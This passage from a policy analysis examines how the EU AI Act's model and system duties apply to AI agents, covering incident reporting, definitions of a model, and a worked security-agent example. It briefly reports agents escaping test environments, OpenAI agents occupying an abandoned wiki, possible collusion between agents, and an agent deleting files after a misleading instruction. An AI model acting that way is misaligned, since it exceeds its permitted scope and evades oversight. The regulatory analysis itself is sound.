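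Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases at all, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape their testing environment. The AI Office's questions to both companies suggest that it believes it may look into the matter, though asking for information does not establish a breach.

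What companies have told the Office varies from case to case:

| Incident | Known report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it to the Office |
| Anthropic's models and outside organisations | No formal report publicly known; Anthropic volunteered documents, which the Office considered insufficient |
| OpenAI's "RubyGems" incident | No formal report when the Commission commented in September |
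| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | Formal incident report, date undisclosed |

In the third case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on how serious it was, and the Act does not clearly define the threshold.

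The wiki case, which was not a security test, shows a weakness in the Code's deadlines. OpenAI's agents had occupied an abandoned website for two months, exchanging messages in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and according to The Next Web, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The deadlines start only when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring can take months to report without missing one. The Code separately requires companies to monitor models inside their own systems. This is meant to prevent such delays, but it helps only if the agents run in a system that the company watches.

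The new Article 75 does not fill these gaps. Its incident-reporting rule applies to high-risk systems such as the hiring assistant, and an agent in a security test is usually not high-risk. For such an agent, the AI Office has to rely on the provider's duties for the model, and it must first establish that the model was on the EU market or that the provider owed those duties for another reason.

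## Proposals for drawing the line between model and system

To enforce the model duties against the provider of an agent, the AI Office has to separate the model from the software around it, but the Act doesn't define "AI model". Some researchers have proposed a definition. Others think regulators should focus less on where the model ends and more on what an agent can do and where it operates. None of these proposals binds the Commission, but it could adopt a definition in its Guidelines without amending the Act.

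### A boundary at the trained parameters

The most detailed definition comes from Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They first collected existing definitions from 37 academic papers, selected from 896 they screened, and from more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models.

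Many of these definitions come from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by way of the OECD. In the textbook, an agent's model represents how the world works and predicts what an action would lead to, while another part of the agent chooses the action. In today's agents, the language model usually chooses the action itself. The OECD broadened its use of the word "model" to account for this, and Sun and colleagues found five different descriptions of the term in a single OECD document from 2024. The inconsistency did little harm there because the document deliberately avoided questions of liability, but the EU drew on the OECD's work for a law in which these terms determine who owes which duties.

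Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters and their architecture, the exact specification of how the parameters turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface with the outside world, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. They assign a doubtful part to a model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They also include the architecture in the model because parameters can't produce anything without it.

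This settles several cases:

- A system prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but it is text, so it is not part of the model.
- A database that the software searches for relevant documents is not part of the model either, whereas the data used in training falls within the model's scope.
- An adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to adjust a finished model, is part of the model because it is useless on its own.

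Filters are harder to classify because some only search for forbidden words and have no trained parameters, while many others are small neural networks. Sun and colleagues answer "maybe" for filters in one table, but elsewhere treat them as parts of the system. Under another of their rules, trained parts form one model if they produce a single result together and could not produce it separately. A classifier that checks finished answers can work without the language model's parameters, so it is best seen as a second model inside the same system.

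The memory store and the software that calls tools make an agent a system, but Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools themselves are part of it. In the earlier example of the train to Lyon, the code that sends the timetable request is clearly part of the system, but the rail operator's site may be outside it.

Companies' own labels are a poor guide to where a model ends and a system begins. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7, and Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters in the product. Sun and colleagues argue that a company that sells a model, a system prompt and a filter as one package still has the duties of a model provider, but that the filter is not part of the model. They recommend that each provider state in its documentation where it thinks its model ends.

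In one of their cases, a clear boundary between model and system helped to divide responsibility between two companies. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the chatbot app on another company's language model and argued that the model could already write sexual content. The court looked at what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and the safety settings. The boundary helps less with an integrated product, where one company is responsible for both the model and the system.

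Sun and colleagues want systemic-risk duties to stay with the model's provider rather than follow the agent. Under their proposal, the provider may meet those duties with filters and other measures outside the model. They argue that lawmakers who want to regulate more than the model should write an explicit rule instead of stretching the word "model". But a definition of the model doesn't determine how a provider must test it, and even a precisely defined model can be tested inside a larger system.

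### Three proposals for agents

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published *Ahead of the Curve: Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* in June 2025, a month before the Code came out. The paper describes an agent as a general-purpose model with scaffolding on top. On this view, Chapter V covers a developer that builds an agent on its own model, and also requires the developer to consider agents that others build on that model.

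The Future Society would divide the work among the companies in the value chain, which runs from the model to its final use. The model's provider would map the broad ways harm could arise, the agent's provider would work out more specific scenarios, and the company using the agent would have the simplest task, comparable to filling in a form. Staes-Polet says model providers have a particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources. Under this approach, the systemic-risk duties stay with the model's provider but extend to what the model does in an agent. This is close to the in-context reading.

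*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) draws a stricter line between model and system. It classifies an agent as a system, not a model, so systemic-risk duties stay with the model's provider and do not pass to the agent or its provider. Even if one company makes both the model and the agent, its duties for each are separate.

Nannini and colleagues think an agent's provider should start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than by classifying its architecture. Most agents have a similar design, but one that answers customers' questions is mainly subject to transparency requirements, while one that screens CVs is high-risk.

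Assessing a high-risk agent would cover much that a test of the model leaves out. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a summary of the paper, Smith calls for a limited catalogue of tools, a memory that the provider can replay, and automatic checks on whether the agent has drifted from the behaviour the provider assessed. In Smith's view, a provider that can't trace such drift can't meet the high-risk requirements. Smith presents this as the law today, although the 2026 amendment postponed those requirements to December 2027 at the earliest.

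A replayable memory would also help evaluators assess systemic risk, because they could repeat a test with the same stored notes. Versioned tools and memory might have helped SecureBio find out why ChatGPT agent changed during two of its tests.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the Act more fundamentally. It calls the Act "artifact-centric" because it regulates models and systems as separate technical objects with fairly stable risks, whereas an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and the permissions people give it. The paper illustrates this with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. Claude's results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially with better models and oversight tools, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and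 ordered live fish.

The losses were trivial and had nothing to do with systemic risk. But the example counts against the whole-product reading as well as the model-only one, because even a thorough test of the finished product in Anthropic's offices could have missed what happened at the newspaper.

Gardhouse and colleagues raise the further problem that many companies shape what an agent does, but none sees the whole. The model's provider can't foresee every set of tools customers might connect. The companies that make those tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to involve them. The 2026 amendment helps in one situation, when a company turns another company's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that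 nobody should adapt the system in this way.

Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at the environments in which agents work, and to draw on contract, liability and financial law. As a first step, the AI Office or another central body could pool the information companies already have to provide. They don't propose to transfer Article 55 to agents or to name one company responsible for everything.

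Two American state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, attach the heavier duties to large developers instead of relying on how a particular model or system is classified. This approach avoids some disputes about boundaries, but it leaves out a small company with a very capable agent. It also determines only who has duties, so a large developer would still have to work out whether to test its model or its agent.

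Risks that arise between agents fit none of these boundaries well. For example, two companies' purchasing agents might each respond sensibly to the other, yet together buy up the entire supply of an essential part. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* points out that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the propensities to evaluate. But Gardhouse and Oueslati's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* objects that the Code gives no guidance on how to mitigate such risks, or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

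### Dividing duties by control and foresight

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes principles for dividing duties instead of a technical boundary. Under these principles, a company's responsibility should increase with its control over the relevant part of the AI, its ability to foresee the harm, the benefit it receives, and its ability to address the problem.

All four principles lead to the same result for a company that sells an agent built on its own model. The company chose the memory and the tools, knew about them before launch, earns money from the agent, and has the staff to test it. The principles lead to different results for a customer's agent. The customer controls the tools and can better foresee how people will use them, but often only the model's provider has the skill and access to find out how dangerous the model could become with those tools.

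Teichmann would have providers of models with systemic risk keep track of significant products built on those models, so that they can quickly warn the companies that make them, much as in a product recall. He notes that one company can be model provider, system provider and user at once, but he doesn't discuss whether that widens its systemic-risk assessment. The principles are more useful for deciding which company should do a task than for deciding how large the task should be. Under them, though, a company can hardly call it unfair to have to test tools it selected itself.

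### The case for keeping the assessment at the model

The most obvious argument for a narrow assessment is legal certainty, which is why Recital 97 calls for a clear distinction between general-purpose models and AI systems. A provider can identify a trained network and estimate the computation used to train it, but a product changes every few weeks and has no clear boundary. Products are also difficult to classify. In a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively assign nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI uses to a risk class. That study concerned the draft Act's risk classes, so it shows how uncertain rules based on use can be, but not that companies can't describe their own agents.

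A narrow assessment would not make the law certain either, because a company could know exactly where its model ends and still not know which risks count as systemic. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, says that many of the most important provisions on general-purpose AI allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

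Another argument is that companies should not have to assess the same thing twice. An agent that screens job applicants will have to meet the high-risk rules, and Nannini and colleagues list eight other EU laws that can apply to agents, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and online platforms. If the systemic-risk assessment also covered every part of the agent, its provider might have to examine the same insecure database under three laws. Sun and colleagues list duplicated compliance work as one danger of an unclear boundary.

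Some overlap is deliberate, since Recital 97 of the EU AI Act applies both the model duties and the system duties to a company's own products. Overlap is a strong objection to auditing the whole product for systemic risk, but a much weaker one to testing the model with the product's tools, because the rules for an ordinary chatbot don't require anyone to measure whether those tools make a cyberattack easier.

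Assessing the model can also save work when many products use it. If a provider trains its model not to reveal sensitive training data, every product built on that model benefits. Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the Act but accept that this is more reliable than asking each agent's developer to add a similar safeguard. However, how much work this saves depends on the risk being assessed. The earlier experiments with memory systems suggest that a result from a model without memory may not hold for a product with memory.

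A company with its own products could also demand equal treatment. If the chatbot company from the earlier comparison had to assess its whole product, it would have more work than the API company for an equally capable model, and perhaps nobody would assess the API customers' products for systemic risk. Developers might then leave risky products to partners. The Commission could reply, using Teichmann's principles, that the two companies differ in what they control and can foresee. The Code also narrows the gap by requiring the API company to test with realistic tools too.

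Supervisors have limited capacity. METR employs about 30 people to evaluate mainly one group of risks, those from models acting as agents, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The AI Office could hardly check complete assessments of every product that runs on an advanced model. It could more easily check whether a provider chose realistic tools for its tests.

Some supporters of a wider view would look beyond the product too. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the Commission's Futurium forum, argues that the right unit for agents is the single action, since a thoroughly tested model can still delete a customer's files after a misleading instruction. The post is about human oversight of high-risk systems, and the idea suits that purpose. Looking at single actions can't replace an assessment before launch, when the agent hasn't acted yet, but the post's example is a good reason to keep monitoring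 afterwards.

### One agent under three boundaries

A security company sells an agent that finds and fixes weaknesses in its customers' software. The agent runs on the company's own model, which was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The agent keeps notes on each customer's network across sessions, uses a terminal and a browser, and has a separately trained filter that blocks answers that resemble attack instructions.

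The table compares what the company would have to assess for systemic risk under three boundaries. The first column uses Sun and colleagues' definition of a model. The second uses the Code's approach, which the European Commission also follows when it includes a model's "agentic use" in risk management. The third treats the agent as a complete system, as Nannini and colleagues define it. Neither group proposed its definition as the limit of a systemic-risk assessment, so the first and third columns show what would follow if the Commission used those definitions that way.

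| Part of the agent | Trained parameters only | Model in its expected set-up | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, including trained refusals and skill with tools | Included | Included | Included |
| System prompt | Left out | Used in tests where it could affect the risk | Included |
| Memory | Left out | Tests use this memory or an equivalent one, if it could affect the risk | Included, as is the security of the stored notes |
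| Terminal and browser | Left out | Tests use these tools or equivalent ones | Included, with the limits on what each may do |
| Output filter | Left out as a separate model | Tested if the company relies on it; the model is also tested without it | Included as sold |
| Permissions that a customer grants | Left out | Included as far as the company can foresee them | Only the options that the company offers |

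Suppose the company wants to know how far its model could get into a bank's network. Under the first boundary, evaluators describe the network, and the model writes commands that nobody runs. Under the second, the model can run its commands in a simulated network, read the results and use notes from earlier sessions. The second test is much closer to what a criminal with a copy of the model could do.

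The first boundary is hard to maintain once the company relies on the output filter as a safeguard, because the company then has to test the filter, which lies outside the parameters.

The whole-agent boundary also covers failures that have less to do with the model, such as a leak of stored notes. In the earlier chatbot example, such a leak fell under other laws. That is less clear here, because the notes list weaknesses that the model found, and a leak of thousands of customers' notes would give attackers a list of targets. If only a very capable model could have produced that list, the company should consider the leak under the second boundary too.

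None of the three proposals fully covers how customers use the product. A hospital might let the agent change live servers unsupervised at night, even though the company tested it only with a person approving each change. The company can prepare for this by testing the agent without approvals, or by designing the product so that customers can't turn approvals off.
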